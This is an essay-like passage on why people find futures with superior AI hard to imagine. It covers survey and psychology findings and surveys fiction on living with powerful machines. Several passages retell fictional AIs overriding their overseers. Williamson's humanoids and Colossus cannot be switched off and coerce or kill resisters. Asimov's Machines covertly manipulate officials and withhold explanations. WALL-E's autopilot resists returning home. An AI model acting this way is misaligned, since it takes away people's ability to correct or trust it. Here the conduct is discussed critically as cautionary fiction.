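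One barrier is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death become anxious and protect themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and playing down the message. Someone who hears that superintelligence will kill everyone may drop the subject before picturing it.

Some people may avoid thinking about death, but the Budapest students readily described burning cities. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an apparent counterexample, the television film *The Day After* (1983), which affected public opinion about nuclear weapons even though it was about mass death. They argue that many people at the time had seen bombed cities in the Second World War and could relate the film to their own lives. If so, a familiar setting can outweigh the wish to avoid thinking about death.

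A more convincing explanation is that people can't see themselves in such a future. People remember information better when they connect it with themselves, a finding psychologists call the self-reference effect. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that AI takeover scenarios give people nothing to connect with, because nobody has lived near a swarm of deadly nanomachines or watched a superintelligence build something incomprehensible. A nurse who reads such a scenario can't tell what she would be doing while it happened.

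Fiction ought to make such a future easier to picture. In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, Finn (2025) argues that well-made stories let readers feel what it might be like to live in a possible future, partly because the author has to settle practical details, such as whether an invention needs to be plugged in. But the best-known AI films usually put viewers in the place of a fugitive or a soldier, and give little idea of what it would be like to vote, bring up a child or look for work in a world with more capable machines.

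The last barrier, exponential growth bias, is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a constant factor in each period. Experiments have found it even in highly educated people who know about the bias. Suppose that a machine can complete, without help, a task that takes a skilled person one hour, and that the length of task it can manage doubles every four months. After *t* months, the length in hours is

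length = 2^(*t*/4)

Two years contain six four-month periods, so the machine reaches 2^6, or 64 hours. Someone who intuitively adds an hour each period instead of doubling will expect 1 + 6, or 7 hours.

| Months from now | Length if it doubles (hours) | Length if it gains an hour (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 20 | 32 | 6 |
| 24 | 64 | 7 |

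The two forecasts are identical after four months and only an hour apart after eight, so people would hardly notice the mistake early on. After two years, one forecast gives seven hours, which is less than a working day, and the other gives 64 hours, or eight working days. A person who expected the smaller figure would have pictured an assistant who needs new instructions every morning, but would get one who can work alone for more than a week.

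Trippenbach and colleagues think exponential growth bias makes fast scenarios feel unrealistic, including *AI 2027*, a detailed account from 2025 of machines that speed up AI research. That seems plausible, but the example assumes that the doubling continues. Someone who expects shortages of electricity or data to slow progress is disagreeing about the facts rather than showing the bias.

### Which warnings move people

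Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which warnings would make people act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to do something such as sign a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as important.

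Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, roughly the age of the Budapest students, coming fourth.

This fits the idea that people respond to futures in which they can picture themselves, since almost anyone can picture losing a job. But respondents may have been able to picture extinction and considered it unlikely, as the public does in other surveys that Trippenbach and colleagues cite. The test can't separate these explanations because it didn't measure what respondents could imagine or what they expected. The team acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that the psychological barriers apply to AI.

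The scores are also relative, so a message can come last of six and still persuade some people. In various polls, about 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Three messages are also very few for a whole theme. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme. Unlucky wording could have lowered the existential-risk score in the same way. The test is a useful warning to campaigners who want to open with extinction, but it is weak evidence about why people don't respond.

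### Machines that might feel

People may also find it hard to picture a machine with feelings. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes an experiment by Caviola and Ladak in which participants imagined that it was the year 2200 and that they had spent an hour on a video call with Emma, a friendly new co-worker. They then learned that Emma was an AI and that experts unanimously agreed she had real feelings. Even so, 70 percent attributed more sentience (the capacity for experiences such as happiness and suffering) to an ant than to Emma.

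The researchers tried making Emma more convincing. In different versions, participants imagined working with her for a year, or learned that she was a digital copy of a human brain, had a perfectly lifelike robot body, or had a biological body with a chip for a brain. None of these changes raised her clearly above the ant.

Caviola suggests that a failure of imagination may partly explain the doubt. People are poor at predicting their own emotional reactions, and participants may have pictured a slightly stiff robot even though the description said that nobody could tell Emma from a human. Spending a year with a real Emma might affect them far more than reading about her did.

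But many participants said Emma couldn't have feelings because she wasn't biological. In another experiment, people rated a "digital human" as only about half as sentient as a biological one, despite reading that both had the same capacity for experience. These people may have pictured the machine well enough and rejected on principle the claim that it could feel, which is a respectable position in philosophy. Failure of imagination is therefore at most part of the explanation, and nobody has measured how large a part.

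Americans were more open to the idea when researchers asked about it in general terms. In a national survey that Caviola cites, the median estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2050. Someone who gives that estimate may still be unable to picture any particular machine having experiences. The Budapest students, by contrast, could picture a robot war but didn't expect one. Sentience Institute surveys also found that Americans attributed more mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021.

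### Why good futures are scarcer than bad ones

Good futures with superior machines are much harder to picture than bad ones, and the psychological barriers don't explain why, since they make any such future harder to take in. The American critic Fredric Jameson offered one possible answer in *Archaeologies of the Future* (2005), which argues that utopian fiction is most revealing when it fails. In his view, writers can only build an imaginary society from what they know of their own. When they try to describe a truly different one, the description becomes vague or slips back into something familiar. An attentive reader can then see what their shared society is unable to imagine, even if the utopia is useless as a plan. Jameson, a Marxist, thought the economic system people live under largely sets this limit.

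The students' good futures fit Jameson's argument well. When they pictured the best world they could, they often imagined the same house and chores without the effort. None of the hopeful answers that Vicsek and Pinter quote describes a change in who owns the machines or who decides what they do. But the bad futures also consisted of familiar things, such as civil war and dictatorship. If people can only rearrange what they know, they should also have trouble inventing new disasters. The argument better explains why the students' good futures were so limited than why they imagined bad ones so easily.

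A simpler explanation is that plots need conflict. Several students proposed this themselves, and one said that a future in which everyone is happy offers less potential for drama. Writers tend to show a happy society briefly and then threaten it, which may be why some students found their hopeful images in the early parts of films. Dante's *Inferno* has also long been more popular than his *Paradiso*, and he wrote both in the early fourteenth century, well before modern capitalism. This slightly favours the conflict explanation over Jameson's economic one.

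A plot needs conflict but not a catastrophe. Two sisters can quarrel over an inheritance in a world where machines have cured cancer, and Iain M. Banks set much of the trouble in his Culture novels at the edges of a contented society. Writers could therefore show good futures more often than they do. But bad futures also come from outside film. Qubit's *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni* (2026) points out that when a leading AI company warns that its systems could endanger civilization, it also makes its technology seem more important. Companies would still have that incentive if films became more optimistic.

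People may also lack a shared picture of a good future because they disagree about what it would be, whereas nearly everyone agrees that extermination would be bad. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) contrasts Pope Leo's concern for human dignity with Elon Musk's forecast that money will disappear and work will become optional. It describes people in Musk's future as "pet labradors" to a superintelligence that makes every meaningful decision. Some readers would find that life delightful and others degrading. The Budapest students were similarly divided. Several hoped that machines would take over people's tasks, but one described her bad future as a world in which machines do everything and people sit at home, as in the film *WALL-E*.

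Many students struggled to describe a favourite future in detail, even in an interview where nobody was arguing with them, and the futures they did describe were mostly about ease. If disagreement were the main obstacle, each student should have been able to describe one, and the descriptions should have varied widely. Disagreement better explains why no hopeful future has become as widely known as *The Terminator*. A politician loses some supporters by saying whether people will still work, and more by saying who will be able to overrule the machines, but hardly anyone objects to a promise of clean dishes.

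Many people may not yet have a firm enough opinion of AI to disagree about it. In the survey that Dessewffy discusses, between 41 and 45 percent of respondents in each of five countries, including Hungary, were neutral about AI's merits or said they didn't know.

The need for conflict fits the interviews best, because it explains why the bad futures came with plots and the good ones didn't. Researchers could test the explanations by giving people well-made hopeful stories and then asking them to imagine good futures. If a shortage of stories is the problem, the answers should become richer. If Jameson is right, people should still describe the present with better appliances. If disagreement matters most, they should produce detailed futures that other people would hate. Contests and workshops that ask writers for hopeful futures could supply the stories.

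## What ways of living together have stories worked out?

Writers have been inventing ways of living with superior machines for more than a century, some in surprising detail. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of Cambridge surveyed 300 fictional and factual works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a fear that mirrors it.

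People hope machines will let them live much longer (immortality), but fear that whatever lives on will no longer be them (inhumanity). They hope for a life free of work (ease), but fear that nobody will need them (obsolescence). They hope machines will satisfy their desires (gratification), but fear that people will no longer need one another (alienation). They hope for power over others (dominance), but fear that the machines will turn against them (uprising).

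Control connects each hope to its fear. A general with a robot army has dominance while the army obeys him and an uprising when it stops. In a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal argues that control is bound to be shaky, because a machine able to fulfil these hopes would need humanlike qualities, including enough autonomy to choose not to fulfil them. This explains uprisings and the end of *Her*, when Samantha leaves, but it explains obsolescence less well. A machine can do all of a woman's work exactly as she asked, never choosing to disobey, and still leave her feeling useless. Several of the best stories are about a hope that comes completely true.

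The works Cave and Dihal cite range from the *Argonautica*, a Greek epic of the third century BC, to the television series *Westworld*, but nearly all are European or American. It is also fair to ask whose hopes these are. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* responds to their scheme with a gendered reading. Its title plays on Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" (1938), in which two men improve a household robot and one of them marries her.

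The scheme classifies feelings, which aren't enough to describe a society. Anyone who had to live in one of these futures would also want to know who makes the decisions, what people do all day, whether they can refuse or leave, and why the machines keep them at all.

### Protection that nobody can decline

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, Underhill sells clumsy androids in a small town and finds that a competitor has moved in. The competitor's products are small, graceful black humanoids that run their own shop. Their motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One visits his office and asks him to sign over all his property in exchange for its service. When he refuses, it sweetly tells him that he has no choice.

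Williamson shows convincingly how such a takeover might happen. The humanoids offer every home a free trial and deposit so much money at the local bank that the cashier stops lending to Underhill. One of his salesmen resigns because his humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. When Underhill drives through a stop light, a humanoid temporarily helping the police catches up with him. It explains that driving is too dangerous for people, and that nobody will need police once humanoids supervise everyone completely.

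In the end the humanoids forbid anything that could cause an injury, and they operate on the brains of people who resist. Their inventor is Sledge, the old man lodging above Underhill's garage. He built them after his discovery led to a war that destroyed his planet. To prevent misuse, he made them so that no human could interfere with them, which means he can't stop them either. They operate on him too, and he wakes up happy. Underhill goes home and sits with folded hands, because there is nothing left for him to do.

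A single brain on a distant planet controls every humanoid, and it keeps people in its care because its maker gave it a rule to obey and guard them. The humanoids ignore orders whenever obeying would conflict with guarding. Looking back in 1991, Williamson thought the story's emotional force came from his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch. His frightened mother had kept him in a crib too long, and he had felt overprotected by people he couldn't hate because he loved them. Readers who have never met a superior machine can partly imagine living with one by remembering being small children under somebody's loving supervision.

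### An economy that nobody can check

Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* points out that Williamson's humanoids and Isaac Asimov's robots follow much the same rules. The first of Asimov's Three Laws forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, and obedience comes second. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*, Asimov (1950) used these laws to imagine a far gentler society than Williamson's.

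In 2052, four Machines manage the economies of four Regions. War has ended. Human officials still hold office, supply the Machines with data and act on the results. But small things are going wrong. A canal in Mexico is two months late, a steel company has overproduced, and a mercury mine in Spain is producing too little. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, tours the Regions to find out why.

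None of the officials he meets feels ruled by the Machines. The head of the Tropic Region calls his Machine a labour-saving device that people could do without. The head of the European Region knows that her Region has become an appendage of the North on the Machine's advice, and she doesn't mind. The northern official insists that the Machine is only a tool. He says it can't even replace the buyers who grade cotton by handling a tuft of it, because nobody knows exactly what they are testing.

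Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent taking orders from the Machines. He thinks they are disobeying on purpose to discredit them, and he wants to ban the group. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that disobedience wouldn't work, because a Machine treats an executive's habit of disobeying as one more piece of data. Suppose it wants a steel mill to produce 900 tonnes, and it knows that the director always makes 10 percent less than it recommends. If *q* is the output it wants and *r* is the share he holds back, then

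recommendation = *q* / (1 − *r*) = 900 / 0.9 = 1,000 tonnes

The director makes 900 tonnes and believes that he has rebelled.

Calvin concludes that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole. Humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed the Machines, so they are moving their enemies out of important jobs as gently as possible. One factory owner loses his plant but finds work as an engineer in another. When Byerley asked about the errors, the Machines answered that the matter "admits of no explanation", which Calvin takes to mean that an explanation would make people unhappy.

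People in this world have jobs, hold office and complain about one another. They can refuse any of the Machines' instructions, but refusing doesn't change the outcome. The Machines could be steering them towards a farming society or a caste system without telling them, and Calvin would not know. When Byerley calls this horrible, Calvin replies that it may be wonderful.

Calvin might also be wrong, and she admits to Byerley that she is guessing. It is hard to think of evidence that would refute her, because she could explain either the mine's recovery or its failure as the Machines' plan, and an ordinary fault would look the same. Shmoop's study guide, *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*, explains that a purely human check of the Machines is impossible because earlier computers helped to build them. Calvin's argument about disobedience also works only for people with steady habits,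 since the Machines couldn't correct for a director who set his output by rolling dice. The most powerful official on Earth therefore can't tell a benevolent Machine from a broken one, and I think that is a strange thing to call "wonderful".

### Peace under threat

Unlike Asimov's Machines, which hide their power, the computer in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, broadcasts its power. The United States gives Colossus control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain, where no enemy can reach it. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link. When the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile, and one missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. The computers merge, and the new ruler offers humanity "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death", as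 quoted in All The Tropes' *Colossus*.

People built Colossus to prevent war, and war does end. Strange Horizons quotes the machine as saying, "This objective is now attained." The film shows little of ordinary life under this peace because it stays with the designer, Forbin, who lives under constant surveillance and has to invent a love affair to get time alone with a colleague. Nobody can refuse Colossus's rule. It orders the execution of programmers who try to overload it, and it detonates two missiles after catching technicians secretly disarming others. It also plans to clear half a million people off Crete to make room for a bigger computer.

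This is the crudest of the arrangements, but the logic behind it is good. A deterrent works only if an enemy can't disable it, so the Americans made Colossus impossible to disable, even for themselves. Sledge had made the same mistake with his humanoids. The film is less convincing about why Colossus keeps anyone alive. A world without people would have no wars either, and nothing in Colossus's original job required it to raise humanity to new heights, as it promises to do.

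### Comfort and dependence

E. M. Forster published "The Machine Stops" in 1909, before anyone had built an electronic computer. Vashti, its main character, lives alone in a small, six-sided underground room. Buttons bring her food, music, a bath and a bed. She knows thousands of people, whom she sees on a glowing plate and would hate to touch. She gives short lectures on the history of music. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, asks her to visit in person, and she can't see why he would want that.

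In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", Vashti is busy all day, but nobody's survival depends on anything she does. A committee is nominally in charge, but no living person understands the whole Machine. Visitors to the surface need a permit and a respirator. When her son Kuno climbs out without permission, the authorities threaten to expel him to the open air, which they believe would kill him.

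Forster's Machine isn't superintelligent and may not be intelligent at all. It looks after people because their ancestors built it to. When it begins to fail, the music develops odd noises and the bathwater starts to smell, and people complain for a while, then get used to it. Eventually the system that repairs the Machine needs repair itself, and everyone underground dies. A society could become just as dependent on a superior mind, and the mind's good intentions wouldn't help if it broke down.

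The Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008) shows a kinder arrangement. After centuries aboard a luxury starship, the descendants of people who left a rubbish-covered Earth ride about in floating chairs and drink their meals from cups. They have grown too heavy and weak to walk easily, but they seem cheerful. The captain makes the announcements while the autopilot flies the ship. When a living plant turns up, proving that people could go home, the autopilot tries to get rid of it. The autopilot is following a secret order never to return, not pursuing ambitions of its own. The head of the company that built the ship gave that order some seven hundred years earlier, and it still governs the passengers' lives long after his death.

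In *WALL-E*, the captain struggles to his feet and flips the autopilot's switch to manual. The scene is stirring, but he succeeds only because the switch is within his reach and the autopilot hasn't thought to guard it properly, which a superintelligent one would presumably have done long before.

### Machines that enjoy themselves

The Culture, the civilization in Iain M. Banks's novels, is probably fiction's most detailed example of people and intelligent machines living together happily. Banks's essay *A few notes on The Culture*, first posted online in 1994, describes thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy, mostly on enormous ring-shaped habitats. Very powerful artificial intelligences called Minds run the ships and many of the habitats.

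In the Culture, anyone can call a vote on anything. Everyone the result would affect, human or machine, has one vote, and a machine usually carries out the decision. The Culture has manners instead of laws, and people enforce them by not inviting offenders to parties. A murderer gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he doesn't kill again. This resembles the supervision in Williamson's fiction, except that the rest of the Culture's population is unsupervised.

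How much the votes matter is debatable. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes the Minds as governing the worlds where people live. Banks himself describes the status of humans aboard a starship as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and allows that the proudest ships may only pretend to listen to them. Fetlińska writes in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* that the protagonists of his novel *Excession* (1996) are machines, and quotes another critic's remark that the main plot goes on over the humans' heads.

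People can leave, however, and this freedom looks more solid than the vote. Someone who quits the Culture loses its technology, and the Culture keeps an eye on where they go. Large groups have left too. After a vote on whether to fight the Idiran War, the ships and habitats on the losing side declared themselves neutral, and many never fully rejoined. Banks argues that this is possible because a ship or habitat has to be nearly self-sufficient to survive in space. A government has little hold over it, and blowing it up would destroy whatever the government hoped to gain. On a planet, an army can surround a rebellious town. The right to leave therefore depends on having somewhere to go. His argument would hardly apply to a town on Earth that wanted to opt out of machines that ran the power grid, the food supply and the banks.

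People in the Culture live for about 350 to 400 years, and they spend the time on study, games, love affairs, travel and work that is indistinguishable from a hobby. Few writers of utopias discuss the fear of obsolescence as openly as Banks, who admits that the Culture's citizens might find this life empty. People hate to feel useless, he writes, and the Culture's good works among poorer civilizations let its citizens feel useful vicariously.

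Banks's account of the Minds' motives is weaker. Other machines design them to want to live and understand things, and to enjoy their own thoughts. Banks argues that such a mind would never fill the universe with copies of itself, because a universe with nothing left to discover would be boring. But by his own account, the Minds get bored because their designers gave them a taste for novelty. A machine designed to want paperclips might never get bored of making them. Curiosity about the galaxy also doesn't explain why a Mind would house millions of humans, who can rarely surprise it.

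Banks also leaves out how the Culture came about. He says its formation was "a lot less easy and more troubled" than its later manner suggests, and calls it an untold story.

### Scientists who can only interpret

Superior minds might neither rule people nor look after them. Chiang (2000) imagined this in "Catching Crumbs from the Table", a one-page story in *Nature*, written as an editorial in a future scientific journal. (He later renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science", as Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews* notes.) Its superior minds are "metahumans", people altered by gene therapy before birth, rather than machines. They share their findings through digital transfers that ordinary brains can't receive, and nobody has sent the fictional journal original research for 25 years.

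Human scientists have become interpreters. Some puzzle over rough translations of metahuman papers, while others take metahuman devices apart to work out the physics or study metahuman laboratories from a distance. They have pointed a neutrino detector at a huge collider under the Gobi Desert, but the detector is also a metahuman invention, and they don't understand how it works.

There is plenty for everyone, so the metahumans have no reason to compete with ordinary people, whom they seem to rarely think about. The editorial suggests that the metahumans might never consider developing a therapy to raise other people gradually to their level. Parents can refuse the gene therapy that would make their child a metahuman, and almost all now do. Those who accept it must either watch their child become incomprehensible to them or cut the child off from other metahumans.

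The editorial writer is trying hard to keep up morale and reminds readers that ordinary humans invented the technologies that made metahumans possible.

### Bringing up a machine

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) starts much earlier, when people still hold all the power. Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, takes a job training digients, software creatures that live in a virtual world and learn roughly as children do. They are charming at first but become demanding, and the company goes bankrupt. Most customers suspend their digients, but Ana and a few others keep theirs running for years, until the virtual world becomes obsolete and they can't afford to move the digients to a new one. One firm would pay for the move in exchange for copies that it can train as sexual partners for its customers.

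An owner can pause a digient, copy it or restore it to an earlier version. The digients have lessons, games and friends, and one wants to become a legal corporation so that he can make his own decisions, including bad ones. They can't leave unless somebody provides the money and computers. Here the humans are the ones who keep the other side, and they do it out of affection and a good deal of stubbornness.

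The novella deals with the years before superintelligence, when no digient is more intelligent than its owner. Ana believes there is no shortcut to the experience a mind gains from two decades of living. Chatbots became fluent without any childhood, which seems to count against her, though fluency isn't the same as judgement. Chiang is at least as interested in the people, and almost everyone who bought a digient as a product gave it up when it became inconvenient.

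| Story | Who decides? | What do people do all day? | Can they refuse or leave? | Why do the machines keep them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" | One brain on another planet | Almost nothing | No | A rule to guard people |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | The Machines, if Calvin is right | Ordinary jobs | Refusing changes nothing | A rule against harming humanity |
| *Colossus* | Colossus | Mostly unshown | No | An order to prevent war |
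| "The Machine Stops" | A committee, in name | Lectures and calls | Visits need a permit | Their ancestors built it to |
| *WALL-E* | The autopilot, on old orders | Sit, eat and watch screens | Only after the captain takes over | The company's orders |
| The Culture | The Minds, with votes | Whatever they enjoy | Yes | The Minds like an interesting universe |
| "Catching Crumbs" | Chiang doesn't specify | Scientists interpret | They can refuse the therapy | Metahumans have no need to compete |
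| *Software Objects* | Human owners | Jobs, and raising digients | Owners can stop | Reversed: owners love their digients |

In the first five rows of the table, the machines keep people because somebody once gave them a rule, an order or a design. Whether life is bearable depends on how well that person chose and whether anyone can still correct any mistakes. Only Banks tries to give superior machines their own reasons for sharing a world with people, and those reasons are incomplete.

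### Japan, China and elsewhere

All eight of these works are British or American. Cave and Dihal later edited *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection of essays on how people in Japan, China, India, Latin America and other parts of the world picture intelligent machines. A single Japanese author is enough to contradict the contrast people sometimes draw between Japanese love of robots and Western fear of them.

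In Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, a scientist builds a robot boy to replace his dead son, then rejects him because he doesn't grow. A kinder professor takes him in. The boy goes to school, though he is far stronger than any human, and spends much of his time settling trouble between people and robots. In *Future* (1967–68), a volume of Tezuka's *Phoenix* series, the last people on Earth live in five underground cities and do as their computers tell them. Two of the computers disagree about what to do with a fugitive, each certain that it is right, and the nuclear war that follows destroys all five cities.

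Mamoru Oshii's animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) deals with the hope of immortality and the fear of inhumanity, which the eight works mostly leave out. A program made for espionage becomes aware and asks the Japanese authorities for political asylum. It then proposes to merge with Motoko Kusanagi, a police officer whose body is almost entirely artificial, so that both can become something new. She asks it to guarantee that she will still be herself, but it can't. The two minds end up sharing a single body.

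Chinese writers have also long imagined living with machines. In an old tale from the *Liezi*, a Daoist text, the craftsman Yan Shi shows King Mu an artificial man who sings and dances, then winks at the king's concubines as the performance ends. The furious king wants to execute Yan Shi, who quickly takes the figure apart to prove that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. In two recent Chinese stories, machines cause trouble in other ways.

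In Hao Jingfang's "Folding Beijing", which won a Hugo Award in 2016, three classes of people take turns using the same ground, and each class's buildings fold away when its turn ends. The poorest class gets eight hours at night, and many of its members sort rubbish by hand. A senior official rejects a proposal to automate the sorting because he doesn't know what the workers would do instead. The machines aren't superintelligent, and human officials make the decisions. But Hao treats what people do all day as a government decision that involves budgets and public order, which is rare in the English-language stories.

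Chen Qiufan's "The Golden Elephant" appeared in *AI 2041* (2021), which he wrote with the technologist Kai-Fu Lee. A family in Mumbai joins an insurance scheme whose premiums fall when its members take the advice on their phones. When the daughter becomes fond of a boy from a lower caste, the premium goes up. Nobody gave the system information about caste, but it detected the pattern in its data. The scheme resembles Asimov's managed economy on the scale of one household. The daughter can refuse the advice, and her parents can see how much that raises their premium.

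Hao worries about officials who manage the poor, and Chen about a company that doesn't know what its own system has learned. Neither concern is especially Chinese, and it would make little sense to read either story as a national opinion about robots.

### What the stories leave out

The eight English-language works contain little about law, negotiation, rival machine powers or slow institutional change. In most of them, one system either is already in charge when the story opens or takes over within weeks. All four subjects appear elsewhere in fiction, and some can be found in these works on a close look.

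Stories about law are the easiest to find. In "The Measure of a Man" (1989), an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, a hearing decides whether Starfleet owns the android Data. In Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), a robot spends most of two centuries persuading courts and legislators to treat him first as free and finally as human, so the story also shows institutions changing slowly. But in both stories people judge a machine that wants rights. Stories in which an ordinary person takes a superior machine to court, wins, and sees it comply are much harder to find. Byerley is the only politician in the eight works who proposes a new measure against a threat to the system, and before he has drafted it, Calvin tells him it will fail.

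Stories also include rival machines. Tezuka's computers destroy each other's cities, and in the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–16) two surveillance systems fight a hidden war. In *Excession*, Minds conspire against one another. Colossus and Guardian merge within days, but most of the other rivals fight. Fiction seldom shows machine powers trading, spying, forming alliances or putting up with each other, though human states spend far more of their time doing these things.

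Slow change is more common in these stories than it looks, but it tends to happen before they begin. Asimov's world came to rely on its Machines gradually, and Banks leaves the Culture's early years untold. Chiang shows more of the change in both his stories. The journal in "Catching Crumbs" first prints discoveries, then second-hand accounts of them, and finally popular summaries that even brilliant readers can't follow. Even so, hardly anyone has written about the years when a parliament passes a bad first law, a court narrows it and the company that owns the machine hires lobbyists.

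Stories usually settle negotiations between people and machines in a single scene. The *Matrix* films end with a truce that the hero arranges in one conversation with the machines' leader. Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Mercy* (2015) goes further by having its intelligent ships claim protection under a treaty between humanity and the Presger, an alien species far more powerful than the humans or the ships. The humans take the claim seriously because they are terrified of breaking the treaty. People negotiating with a superior machine would have no stronger third party to enforce an agreement, and few writers have worked out what else could make the machine keep its word.

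## Can invented stories teach anything true about the future?

In Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Mercy*, a treaty restrains the Presger because Leckie decided it would, and she also invented the Presger, the ships and everyone's reasons for keeping their word. A reader might still finish the novel with a new idea of how a weak party can bind a strong one. Forecasters and literary scholars disagree about whether that reader has learned anything, and much of their disagreement is about what counts as evidence.

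### Evidence from events that never happened

The best-known case against learning from stories comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. He criticizes "generalization from fictional evidence", which means treating an invented event as if it were an observation of how the world works. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, he first spoke of it in a 2003 talk. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complains that when he brings up advanced AI, people mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time.

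He says they treat the films like history, even though they don't believe them. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's nuclear attack, but people ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as they might ask about the fall of a fourteenth-century Italian city-state. "The movie is not believed, but it is available," he writes. Psychologists use "availability" for how easily an example comes to mind, which people often mistake for a sign of how common something is.

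Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had argued that Vernor Vinge didn't expect brain-computer interfaces to make people much more intelligent, because the most advanced traveller in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* isn't very powerful. Yudkowsky objected indignantly that the traveller had lost most of his hardware. Then he realized that he was arguing about invented events as if they had happened.

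Much of the damage, in his view, happens before anyone estimates a probability. He measures it in bits, where each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. He calls a future as specific as *The Matrix*, with people kept in capsules, a "100-bit proposition", which makes it one possibility among 2^100. With 98 bits of evidence, only 2^2, or four, would remain. Nearly all the work therefore goes into finding the last few candidates, and someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped it. (Nobody has counted the possible futures, so the 100 is only for illustration.)

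Journalists ask Yudkowsky whether the future will be like *2001* or like the film *A.I.* He compares this to asking whether a government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, as if those were the only options. People who start from *The Matrix* think about armies and who would win. They are less likely to ask how many different kinds of mind engineers might build, or how much depends on the way they build the first one.

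### Why a detailed plot feels likelier than it is

A novelist has to choose details that a forecaster could leave uncertain. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero boards an alien spacecraft with a 30 percent probability of carrying a titanium sword, 20 percent a crowbar and 45 percent a mysterious black discus. No one could read a whole novel like that, so a real author picks one weapon, and each such choice makes the story less likely to match what happens.

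As an illustration, take a plot with five steps. A company builds a superintelligent machine, the machine escapes its control, it seizes the power grid, governments attack it, and a small group of survivors defeats it. Suppose that each step is 80 percent likely if the ones before it have happened. The chance of the whole plot is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

The plot has only a 33 percent chance of happening as told, even though each step looks likely on its own. With ten such steps, the chance would be about 11 percent.

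Detail tends to make a story seem more likely to readers, even though each added detail makes it less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though a break could also happen without an invasion. The invasion gave them a reason to expect a break, just as a good plot gives readers reasons to expect what happens next.

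The calculation is a reason not to treat a story as a forecast, but it is only weak evidence against the danger the story is about, because people might lose control of a machine in many ways that don't involve the power grid. The author's worry would also be justified if the survivors lost in the last step, even though the story's ending would then be wrong.

### Why a whole library can mislead

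Reading more stories doesn't necessarily make people better at judging which futures are likely. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that if films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we should suspect ourselves of overrating those that make good stories. He called this good-story bias. As an example, he asked when readers had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Such an ending "wouldn't be much fun to watch", he wrote, but it may be much more probable than one in which heroes drive off an army of robots.

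A second illustration shows how strong the effect could be. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, of which 5 contain a visible war with machines. Storytellers are 20 times as likely to choose any one of those 5 as any one of the other 95. The war futures then count for 5 × 20 = 100 and the rest for 95 × 1 = 95, so the share of stories about war is

100 / (100 + 95) ≈ 0.51

War occurs in 51 percent of the stories but only 5 percent of the futures. Doubling the number of stories would still leave war in 51 percent of them, because the new authors would also want a good plot.

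A reader who knew how strongly storytellers preferred stories about war could work backwards from the 51 percent to the true figure. The next table shows the result for different strengths of that preference.

| How much likelier storytellers are to choose a war future | Share of futures that contain a war |
|---|---|
| No likelier | 51% |
| 5 times | 17% |
| 20 times | 5% |
| 100 times | 1% |

Nobody has measured this preference, so the number of films about robot wars is compatible with almost any chance of a real one.

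Bostrom recommended shifting some confidence from dramatic futures to dull ones. Because extinction can be dull, he thought this correction might raise a person's overall estimate of existential risk, though people sometimes use this kind of argument to dismiss AI danger as something out of *The Terminator*.

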